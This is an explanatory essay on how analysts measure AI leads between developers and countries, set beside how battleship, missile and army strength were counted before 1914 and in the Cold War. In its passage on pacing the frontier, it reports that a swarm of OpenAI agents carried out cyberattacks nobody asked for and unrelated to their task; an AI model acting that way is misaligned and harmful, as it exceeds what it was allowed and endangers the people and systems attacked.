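# Comparing the capabilities of rival AI developers by compute, algorithmic efficiency and deployed performance

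## What is being compared, and why the answer matters

Analysts compare AI capabilities to establish which company or country is ahead, and by how much. Governments use these comparisons when they set export controls and safety rules, and companies quote them to customers and investors. The best-known comparison is between the United States and China, whose developers build nearly all of the strongest models, but analysts use the same methods to compare American companies with each other.

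The result of a comparison depends heavily on what the analyst measures. According to the 2026 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, while the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. The six-month gap makes the race look much closer than the computing gap does. Both figures can be right, because the first describes finished models and the second describes the hardware for making and running them.

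### From chips to users

An AI developer's inputs are chips, the money to buy them, researchers, electricity and data. Compute, the computing capacity used to build and run AI, gets the most attention. Analysts count it either in operations or in chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Because chips vary in make and speed, analysts add them up by converting them to H100-equivalents. A chip with half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent.

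Developers use compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Suppose a shop wants a small model that sorts letters into orders and complaints. In training, a computer goes through 10,000 letters that clerks have already sorted, guesses the pile for each one, and after every guess slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to make the next guess better. The weights stay fixed after training. In inference, the computer uses them to classify each new letter as an order or a complaint.

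If the model has 1,000 weights and uses each of them once per letter, inference takes about 2,000 FLOP per letter, with one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes about three times as much per letter because the computer must also calculate how to change each weight, so training on the 10,000 letters takes about 60 million FLOP. After sorting 30,000 new letters, the shop has used about as much compute on inference as it did on training. If the post piles up, the shop can copy the weights to a second machine and sort twice as fast without training again.

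*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research, and compute used for one is unavailable to the others. A developer's chip count therefore does not show how much compute went into any particular model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a model's results improve with more training compute and also with longer reasoning at inference, so training alone does not determine how well a model performs.

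Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If one developer needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and another needs 50, the second is twice as efficient. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is effective compute. Outsiders have to infer efficiency from the compute a developer used and the results it got, and they seldom know the amount of compute precisely. "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have," the policy researcher Lennart Heim says in Ostrovsky (2026), *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*.

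The trained model is easier to examine, because anyone with access can test it. Deployed performance is what a released model achieves in tests or in use, as opposed to the inputs used to build it. Each test covers a narrow skill, so several organisations combine the results of many tests into a capability index, a single score for the whole model. The choice of tests can determine which models come out ahead. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* describes a November 2024 report by SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation organisation, in which Chinese models led among small models by about seven points on average, while OpenAI's o1-preview led on hard reasoning.

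Rivals can also copy a model, which they cannot do with a chip or a researcher. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them secret and sell access. Competitors can still benefit from a model with secret weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A high test score therefore doesn't prove that the developer did the underlying research itself.

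The compute a developer has for inference determines how many copies of its models it can run. User numbers, adoption surveys and revenue indicate what people do with those copies. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, prefers revenue, telling Ostrovsky that it reflects "people paying for things they find useful". Revenue is a sensible measure, but the data are poor. For the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, the nearest published figure was the revenue of its entire cloud division, $22 billion a year as of September 2025. That figure only sets an upper limit on what the models earn.

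Popular accounts cover this chain unevenly. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* lists five dimensions that most researchers look at: test results, compute, talent, investment and adoption. Compute, talent and investment are inputs, test results measure the trained model, and adoption measures its use. The list omits algorithmic efficiency. It also omits how many copies of a model a country can run, which nobody can work out from a chip count without knowing how developers divide their chips. Different countries can also lead at different stages. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* judged in November 2025 that America was far ahead in compute, that its lead carried over to models, and that China was most likely to dominate in applications.

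Military analysts, who have long faced a version of this problem, distinguish a force count, the number of weapons or other units each rival has, from a qualitative edge, an advantage in how good each unit is. Chips fit this scheme reasonably well, but models fit it badly because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a thousand copies of the same model.

### Dating a lead

Analysts usually state the distance between two models in time, because ten points on an index mean little to a reader who does not know the index. But there are two ways to do it, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Take two imaginary developers and their best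 scores on one index:

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 80 |
| May | 110 | 90 |
| September | 120 | 110 |
| March of the next year | 140 | 120 |

In September the follower scores 110 points. The leader scored 110 in May, so the backward-looking gap is four months. The follower reaches 120, the leader's September score, the following March, so the forward-looking gap is six months. In September the forward-looking gap could only be forecast, using assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI helps to build more AI, which is why people who say "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one.

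Real scores rarely line up so well. If the follower had scored 113 in September, none of the leader's models would have matched that score. The lag would be four months measured from the leader's 110 model, or zero measured from its 120 model, released that same month. An analyst can report the whole range or, as scaling01 prefers, fit a smooth curve to each side's scores and measure the distance between the curves. Fitting curves uses more data but can hide a genuine leap.

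A backward-looking gap also grows between releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 64 days behind when its weights came out and the same model 93 days behind a month later. These figures use public release dates, but a developer may have had its stronger model in private for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A statement about which model leads also needs a date. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks.

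### What a lead is supposed to buy

Governments act on these numbers. President Trump opposes slowing AI development on the grounds that the United States must keep its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. On this reasoning, a small lead rules out almost any delay.

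Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses the lead to make a different argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to its task. His plan would not halt training. It would start with outside evaluators inside every leading company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

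According to Amodei, democracies acting alone can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the steps he backs: limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

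The budget in Amodei's argument is the time a follower would take to draw level with a leader that stood still, which Gan calls catch-up time. Analysts instead publish the backward-looking gap, or raw lead. In Gan's model the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by borrowing the leader's discoveries. As the gap narrows there is less left to borrow, so the follower slows down. Catch-up takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap when the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that borrowing closes each month. A halted leader stays ahead for about twice its raw lead if borrowing supplies four fifths of the follower's initial progress, and for exactly its raw lead if borrowing supplies none.

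In Gan's headline case, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both numbers as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used the model to calculate how much borrowing they imply. The direction of the effect is therefore better founded than its size. A more telling result is that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. The same published gap can therefore mean very different things for how long the leader stays ahead.

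Others think the budget is larger than it looks. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, and argues that they benefit less from following when the leader slows down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the few months' lead in research matters less than the US advantage in compute, which is about nine to one. (ChinaTalk's sixteen-fold figure compares the top laboratories, not the two countries.) With that much compute, Parrack argues, American developers could hold back on research and still match China's pace, and even with models of equal quality the US could run about nine times as many AI workers. These claims depend on the ratio lasting, and one objection Parrack addresses is the failure of export controls.

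Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, replied to Amodei in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 by asking how far ahead counts as "far ahead". Qian had asked this of people in Washington who wanted stricter controls on China so that the United States could feel comfortable about pacing, and none of them had a clear answer. In practice, they seemed to think a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead is ever large enough to justify pacing, and "get ahead first" becomes a standing reason not to regulate.

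Qian attributes the confusion to people lumping the inputs to AI (talent, electricity, data) together with frontier capability and with downstream results such as commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and adoption across the economy. They then treat an advantage in any of these as evidence that China is catching up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two thirds of it, and without advanced chips the rest does not turn into useful compute. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

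This is persuasive on the point Qian examined, whether the United States would lose its lead in frontier models by pacing. The downstream links may still matter for other reasons. The economist Jason Furman, in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), says that having the very best model is important for cybersecurity and military espionage, but that the economy as a whole depends much more on how people use AI in their jobs. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* doubts the military value of a few months' lead, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. If they are right, Qian's question has no single answer. A six-month lead could be decisive in finding software flaws but nearly worthless in equipping an army, so a government that wants a sufficient lead would first have to specify what the lead is for.

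More accurate measurement could itself do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between teams, and each chooses the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium). When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. This is very nearly Amodei's ceiling, and it is lowest when two teams learn that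 they are close. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, one in three if each knows only its own, and five in twelve if both capabilities are public. In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for more than skill.

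Much of the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest in which a bigger lead only improves the odds of winning. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities carries less risk than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which even a small lead almost guarantees a win, which would include a race in which every month counts.

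## The battleship race before 1914

From 1898 to about 1912, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, and both governments measured the race by counting them. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) reports that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. Britain's old rule was to match the next two navies combined. In Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, a member asks the prime minister whether he will order more ships to stay 10 per cent above that level. In the middle of the race, Britain introduced a new kind of battleship, which made the existing count much less meaningful.

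### What HMS Dreadnought changed

Battleships of the early 1900s usually had a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. Germany's Deutschland class, for example, carried four 11-inch guns and fourteen 6.7-inch guns. The lighter guns fired faster, but better gunnery and longer-range torpedoes were pushing the expected range of battle out to 6,000 yards. At that distance, gunners had to wait for the splashes from their shells before correcting their aim. With shells of two sizes falling around the target, they could not be sure which gun had made which splash.

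HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and otherwise only small ones. Eight of the 12-inch guns could fire to the same side, twice as many heavy guns as a Deutschland-class battleship had. Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines instead of piston engines. They gave it a top speed of 21 knots, about two knots faster than the Deutschlands, so its captain could usually choose the distance at which to fight.

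The naval yearbook Jane's Fighting Ships rated the new ship equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Other navies built their own, and people called every ship of the type a dreadnought. Most comparisons then left out older battleships. According to 1914-1918-online, the usual measure of a navy became its number of dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, the latter being faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour. By Jane's rating, though, three older battleships could still face one dreadnought. Fisher, the admiral behind the design, said that every earlier battleship was instantly obsolete, which the naval history site Navy General Board says was not strictly true.

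### How the ratio depended on the ships counted

At the end of 1906 Britain had one dreadnought and Germany had none. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) gives fuller figures for 1908, when both countries had several on order. For August 1914, History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts finished dreadnought battleships, while 1914-1918-online also counts battlecruisers and ships still under construction.

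| Date | Ships counted | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | Older battleships | 63 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 1908 | Dreadnoughts authorised | 12 | 9 | 1.3 |
| August 1914 | Dreadnought battleships completed | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| August 1914 | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, built or building | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

Estimates of Britain's lead in 1908 depend on how older battleships are counted against dreadnoughts. If older ships count for nothing, Britain's advantage over Germany had fallen by 45 per cent, from a ratio of 2.4 to 1.3. If each dreadnought counts as three older ships, Jane's higher rating, Britain had the equivalent of 99 older ships and Germany 53, a ratio of 1.9. Germany had no dreadnought in service until 1909, so older ships would have mattered a great deal in a war in 1908.

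By August 1914 both navies had enough dreadnoughts that the choice of which ships to count mattered less. Britain had 1.5 ships for each German one counting only finished battleships, and 1.7 counting battlecruisers and unfinished ships as well. The count was least reliable in the first years after dreadnoughts appeared, when there were few of them and everyone had to guess how heavily to discount older ships.

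The race looks close or comfortable for Britain depending on the count. Yearly figures from History Learning Site, an educational website, add up to eight British and seven German dreadnought battleships by the end of 1909, apparently counted by date of launch. Huntington, who includes battlecruisers, finds that Germany peaked at 64 per cent of British strength in 1911.

### Whether Britain had thrown away its lead

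Many British critics thought that building the Dreadnought was like deliberately sinking much of the Royal Navy. Britain had far more older battleships than Germany, and a new type gave both countries a nearly level start. Huntington cites a naval expert who reckoned that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Many Germans welcomed the ship for the same reason, although Germany would have to enlarge the Kiel Canal for ships of that size. 1914-1918-online points out that the new type also devalued the ships Germany had already built.

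Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, did not deny that the competition was starting afresh. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942), he argued that the design was inevitable and Britain had to build it first. There is good evidence that it was inevitable. Japan began an all-big-gun battleship five months before Britain did, though a gun shortage left it with only four of its planned twelve 12-inch guns. The United States authorised two comparable ships in March 1905 but did not finish them until 1910, according to 1914-1918-online.

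Fisher's policy of going first avoided a repeat of the 1850s and 1860s, when the Royal Navy followed its traditional policy of letting rivals innovate and then outbuilding them. Huntington shows that for several years this left France equal or superior in the ships that mattered most. France was far behind in sailing ships but had drawn level in fast steam battleships by 1858, when each navy had 29. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads (armoured warships) built or under construction, and Britain had seven. Britain regained its lead by 1866.

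Britain won the race partly because it could outbuild Germany. Britain's 1909 programme had eight large ships and Germany's had four. *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) lists six of the British eight with 13.5-inch guns, while the German ships had 11- or 12-inch guns. The British government raised taxes to pay for its ships. The German government found it much harder to raise new revenue, and it also had to support Europe's largest army. Clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany would lose, according to 1914-1918-online, though German naval leaders were slow to admit it.

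Fisher declared victory too early. In *Secret History*, a 1907 letter to King Edward VII, he boasted that Germany had not begun a single dreadnought by that March and was "paralysed", but Germany launched four in 1908.

### Huntington's quantitative and qualitative races

Huntington wanted to know when arms races lead to war. He distinguished quantitative races, in which each side adds more of the weapons it already has, from qualitative races, in which each side replaces its weapons with better kinds. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, though most races, including the naval race, contain some of both.

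Huntington thought rapid innovation made war less likely, partly because each new weapon starts a new contest, which keeps returning the two sides to something like equality. In a contest of numbers, by contrast, the country with more resources and determination eventually builds a lead that its rival cannot close, and the rival may prefer to fight before it falls behind. He thought long technological leads were rare because separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

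His other reason is the burden at home. A larger fleet takes money and men from civilian life, and a government demanding these sacrifices every year has to stir up hostility towards the enemy to justify them. Eventually war may seem better than continuing to make them. Replacing old weapons need not raise total spending. Huntington notes that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, as the dreadnoughts were coming in.

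Two facts weaken the spending example. Fisher struck 154 old ships off the active list in 1905, which saved money whatever replaced them, and Huntington's figures stop just before the eight-ship programme of 1909. The naval race also fits poorly with his argument about equality. He wrote that Britain could never have established a clear lead in dreadnoughts if Germany had introduced a still better ship in 1909, but Britain itself moved to bigger guns that year and kept its lead. A country that can both innovate and outbuild its rival may still be ahead after a reset.

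The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987 with a table of twelve finished arms races, drawing on the judgements of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. Four of the six races that the table lists as purely quantitative ended in war, compared with one of the six that had a qualitative element. Huntington expected this pattern, but all five of the races that ended in war did so in one of the two world wars, four of them in the second, so they are far from independent evidence.

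The reprint's editors also suggested that the intention to fight might cause the quantitative race, rather than the reverse. A government that expects to fight soon needs large numbers of existing weapons, whereas one that expects years of peace has time for long research. Huntington came close to saying this when he wrote that a country which stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons would be showing that it meant to go to war. The editors added that innovation might let the weaker side pull ahead, and that side might then use its advantage before the other caught up.

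Other critics thought the whole field had neglected the motives for racing. Gray (1974) complained that arms-control specialists had still not studied arms competitions rigorously, and asked why states race at all. *From the Archive* (2021) argues that theorists concentrated on how each side's arming provokes the other to arm and overlooked the underlying political dispute.

The history of the naval race supports that complaint. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Race*, the idea that arms races make war inevitable took hold after the First World War among people who could not otherwise explain the war. 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race worsened relations between Britain and Germany but did not cause the decision for war in 1914. It also reports that until well after 1906 British building policy responded mainly to other concerns, including France and Russia. The U.S.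 Naval Institute article finds no mention of Germany in the sources on the Dreadnought's origins, so the ship that reset the Anglo-German battleship count may not have been a move against Germany.

### Why battleships were easy to count

Battleships were unusually easy to count. They were enormous, and governments launched them before crowds and displayed them at fleet reviews. Germany even set the size of its future fleet by law. A minister told the House of Commons that under those laws Germany should have 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers in 1920 (Hansard, 1910).

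Dreadnoughts were also slow to build. David Lloyd George, then in charge of the budget, told the Commons that two of them would cost taxpayers nearly a penny a year on the income tax "during the two years of construction" (Hansard, 1909). A rival therefore had time to notice new ships and respond before they could fight. Ministers could also argue about future fleets. *The Rival Fleets*, a newspaper report, describes a government forecast that by 1911 Britain would have eight dreadnoughts and four large cruisers, and Germany would have seven dreadnoughts and two large cruisers.

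In 1909, the British government overestimated how fast Germany would build battleships. Its naval attaché in Berlin had reported that Germany was building an extra one, but a shipyard had in fact asked for a contract early to avoid laying off workers. Suspecting that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, Britain ordered four "contingency" dreadnoughts, half of that year's eight. Huntington writes that the fears later proved groundless. Britain knew how many ships Germany had finished, but it was much harder to observe how quickly new ones would arrive.

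A count of ships also did not measure how well their crews could use them. Before Fisher's reforms, Britain kept its reserve ships in port without regular crews, and they often broke down on manoeuvres. Gunnery improved so much that by 1908 most ships shot better at 6,000 yards than they had at 2,000 a few years earlier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. Battleship counts also excluded submarines, whose attacks on merchant shipping brought Britain to a crisis in 1916–17. The two battle fleets fought only one major action, at Jutland in 1916. HMS Dreadnought missed it while under repair, and its one notable success in the war was ramming and sinking a submarine.

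Still, a battleship total was a fair measure of industrial effort, because building twenty dreadnoughts took roughly twenty times the work of building one. Germany adopted the all-big-gun design within a few years, but each ship it added needed its own guns, armour and crew of several hundred, and many months in a shipyard.

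## Counting missiles and tanks in the Cold War

Foreigners could watch battleships being built, but the Soviet Union built its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in secret, in a country where few foreigners could travel. American analysts therefore had to estimate how many there were. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans wrongly came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. The United States had at least as many ICBMs deployed as the Soviet Union throughout those years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

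### How the missile forecasts went wrong

American intelligence agencies set out their forecasts in joint papers called National Intelligence Estimates. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could deploy 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. A footnote explained that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could do. In February 1960 they first estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would probably deploy. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives the estimate as 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Six months later the agencies could not agree on a number for mid-1963. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that the CIA's director favoured 400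 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. Even that was too high, since the first-generation missile, the only type the agencies thought ready at the time, had only four launchers outside the test range, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

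| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | no single figure | 200, 400 or 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| October 1963 | no figure | 105–120 |

The September 1961 forecast turned out to be fairly accurate. By then the analysts had found launch sites under construction and knew roughly how long each took to finish. They were also a little lucky, because technical trouble interrupted the Soviet programme in 1962.

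The earlier forecasts failed because the analysts had good evidence about missile tests and almost none about production. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, admitted this in a February 1961 note, which the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) reproduces. Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

The analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union could build and what it ought to want. They calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to destroy American bomber bases, and concluded that the best time to have them was mid-1961, before the United States moved many of its own missiles into hardened silos. Tests showed that the Soviet missile was powerful and reliable, but showed little sign that it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The analysts later concluded that Soviet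 leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

A search that found no launch sites made little difference to the forecast, because the analysts reasoned that sites might exist where they had not been able to look. The Army's intelligence chief objected in August 1960 that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient produced unrealistically high estimates. The Army and Navy forecast of 200 for 1963 was still too high, but it was the closest. The Air Force, which stood to benefit from a large Soviet threat, consistently gave higher numbers than the other services. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these overestimates by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

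Politicians then compared the missiles the Soviet Union might have in future with those the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association points out that until January 1960, the Defense Department's figures for Congress described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, photographs from U-2 aircraft and Corona satellites were central to replacing these guesses with reliable numbers.

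General alarmism does not fully explain the error, because the same analysts underestimated shorter-range missiles, most of which threatened Europe. In February 1960 they forecast about 250 medium-range missile launchers for mid-1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, although some were for a longer-range type that the forecast did not list.

Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, offered a better explanation in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966). Analysts tended to treat a government as one rational planner and to deduce its weapons from its goal. Marshall and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had traced how Soviet forces developed after 1945 and found that such explanations were often wrong. Forces actually resulted from bargaining between services, old commitments and budgets that changed only slightly each year. When players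 at RAND designed forces in a planning game, they scrapped old weapons faster and spent more on new ones than any real military did. Marshall thought that current programmes were a fair guide to the next four or five years, but that forecasting further ahead required understanding how military bureaucracies made decisions, which nobody yet did well enough.

### What SALT I counted

During the missile gap, American analysts began to count launchers rather than missiles. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) dates the change to estimates of late 1959. A launcher was a better measure of military effort because it came with fuelling equipment, guidance facilities and housing, whereas a missile in a warehouse could not be fired quickly. Launchers were also easier to find from the air.

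The United States and the Soviet Union both counted missile launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Their *Interim Agreement* (1972) banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped launchers on submarines. Each government used its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with these checks or deliberately conceal their forces. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the starting levels at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet ICBM silos, and 656 American and 740 Soviet launch tubes on submarines. In total, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers, 38 per cent more than the 1,710 American ones.

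The agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. The Soviet delegation wanted to count the submarines of America's NATO allies and claimed the right to build more if the allies did. The American delegation rejected the claim.

The largest omission was warheads. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target, but the treaty still counted it as one launcher. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried ten. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would have three warheads each by 1975. That would bring the total on 1,054 launchers to about 2,100 warheads without changing the treaty count.

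American officials understood this when they signed. Their *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) noted that the United States was ahead in warheads and that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting American work on MIRVs. The bargain made sense for the United States in the short term. FAS's *SALT 1* records that the Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year, while the United States had not increased its number of missiles since 1967. Limiting launchers pushed the two countries to compete on quality, which Huntington thought less likely to end in war.

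### Warheads, throw-weight and accuracy

By 1976, the answer to who was ahead depended on the measure. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) compared the two forces in several ways:

| Measure | What it describes | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | Missile launchers and bombers | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Weight that the missiles can carry towards their targets | Soviet Union |
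| Equivalent megatonnage | Power to destroy large areas | Soviet Union |
| Missile warheads | Number of targets that missiles can attack | United States |
| Missile warheads and bomber weapons | Number of targets that the whole force can attack | United States |
| Missile K factor | Power to destroy hardened targets such as silos | United States |

The Harvard professor Paul Doty told Time that American hawks cited throw-weight and doves cited warheads. The Soviet Union had missiles with up to 120 per cent more throw-weight, and the United States had almost twice as many warheads on its missiles.

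Throw-weight measured a missile force's potential better than its present strength. A large missile with one warhead could attack one target, but its designers could later replace that warhead with several smaller ones aimed at separate targets (MIRVs). The Soviet Union began to do this in 1974–75. An official Defense Department history describes the combination of large throw-weight, MIRVs and better accuracy as a real threat to America's Minuteman missiles. Some analysts also compared the throw-weight each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains that the Soviet Union appeared to have an advantage on that measure, which it could use for political pressure.

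Accuracy mattered most against silos. The usual formula for the K factor is a warhead's explosive yield to the power of two thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. A warhead that lands within a quarter of a mile of its target has four times the K factor of one with the same yield that lands within half a mile. The less accurate warhead would need eight times the yield to match it. Time gave about those distances for American and Soviet missiles, respectively. This difference in accuracy helps explain why the Soviet Union built such large warheads and still trailed on this measure.

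The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) calculated how better accuracy would affect a Soviet attack on American missile silos. The Soviet Union might eventually have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads on its ICBMs, but it could probably use only one or two against each silo, because the first explosions would destroy warheads arriving after them. With miss distances of 1,200 to 1,500 feet, such an attack could destroy about 40 to 60 per cent of America's land-based missiles. At 600 feet, it could destroy more than 90 per cent. Better guidance would therefore add more to such an attack than thousands of extra warheads.

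Even that attack would not have disarmed the United States. Submarines carried half of its warheads, and bombers carried about half of its equivalent megatonnage. The CIA reported that about half of the American missile submarines were at sea at any moment, compared with at most 15 per cent of the Soviet ones. At those rates, the United States would have about 22 of the 44 modern submarines allowed by SALT I at sea, and the Soviet Union would have no more than nine of its 62. The higher Soviet limit is therefore a poor guide to which side had more missiles ready to survive a surprise attack.

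### Scoring divisions in Europe

Comparing the armies of NATO, the American-led alliance, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in central Europe was harder because there were many more kinds of weapon. In an example from a 1976 CIA document, one side has twice as many tanks and mortars. The other has three times as many large guns and 2.4 times as many anti-tank guided missiles, so the ratios alone cannot show which side is stronger.

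In the early 1970s a US Army analysis agency developed a method for scoring the strength of military units, called WEI/WUV, according to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017). Analysts first gave each weapon a quality score, or WEI, by comparing its firepower, mobility and ability to survive with those of a standard weapon of the same kind, such as a standard tank. They then gave each kind of weapon a weight, multiplied the number of each weapon by its WEI and its weight, and added the results to get the unit's total value, or WUV. Dividing a division's WUV by that of a standard American armoured division gave its strength in armoured division equivalents, or ADEs.

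Suppose the standard division has 300 tanks and 100 guns, all with a quality of 1. A rival has 250 tanks with a quality of 0.8 and 200 guns with a quality of 1.1. After adjusting for quality, the rival has the equivalent of 200 standard tanks and 220 standard guns. If a tank is worth two guns, the standard division scores 700 and the rival 620, or 0.89 ADEs. If tanks and guns are worth the same, the scores are 400 and 420, so the rival is worth 1.05 ADEs and ranks as the stronger force, although only the weights have changed.

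Soviet planners had a similar method with different weights. The CIA (1977) applied both methods to the same divisions and converted the Soviet ratings to the American scale. A Soviet tank division was worth 0.64 of an American armoured division by the American method and 0.85 by the Soviet one. Mobility may explain part of the difference. A companion CIA document (1977) found that the Soviet method apparently gave mobility less weight than firepower and survivability. A new self-propelled mortar scored 0.80, only slightly above the older towed version's 0.74.

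Critics objected that the weights came largely from professional judgement and that no battle between the two alliances had tested them. The weights also stayed the same in every situation. An anti-tank missile contributed the same points to troops advancing across open ground as to troops defending prepared positions, although it is worth more to the defenders. Adding points also assumes that weapons work independently, but tanks without infantry or artillery may be worth much less than their score. The scores left out training, leadership and supplies. After the Cold War, *Correlation of Forces* (Hogg, 1993) found that the US Army still had no standard, realistic method, and that every available model depended on the values it gave to weapons.

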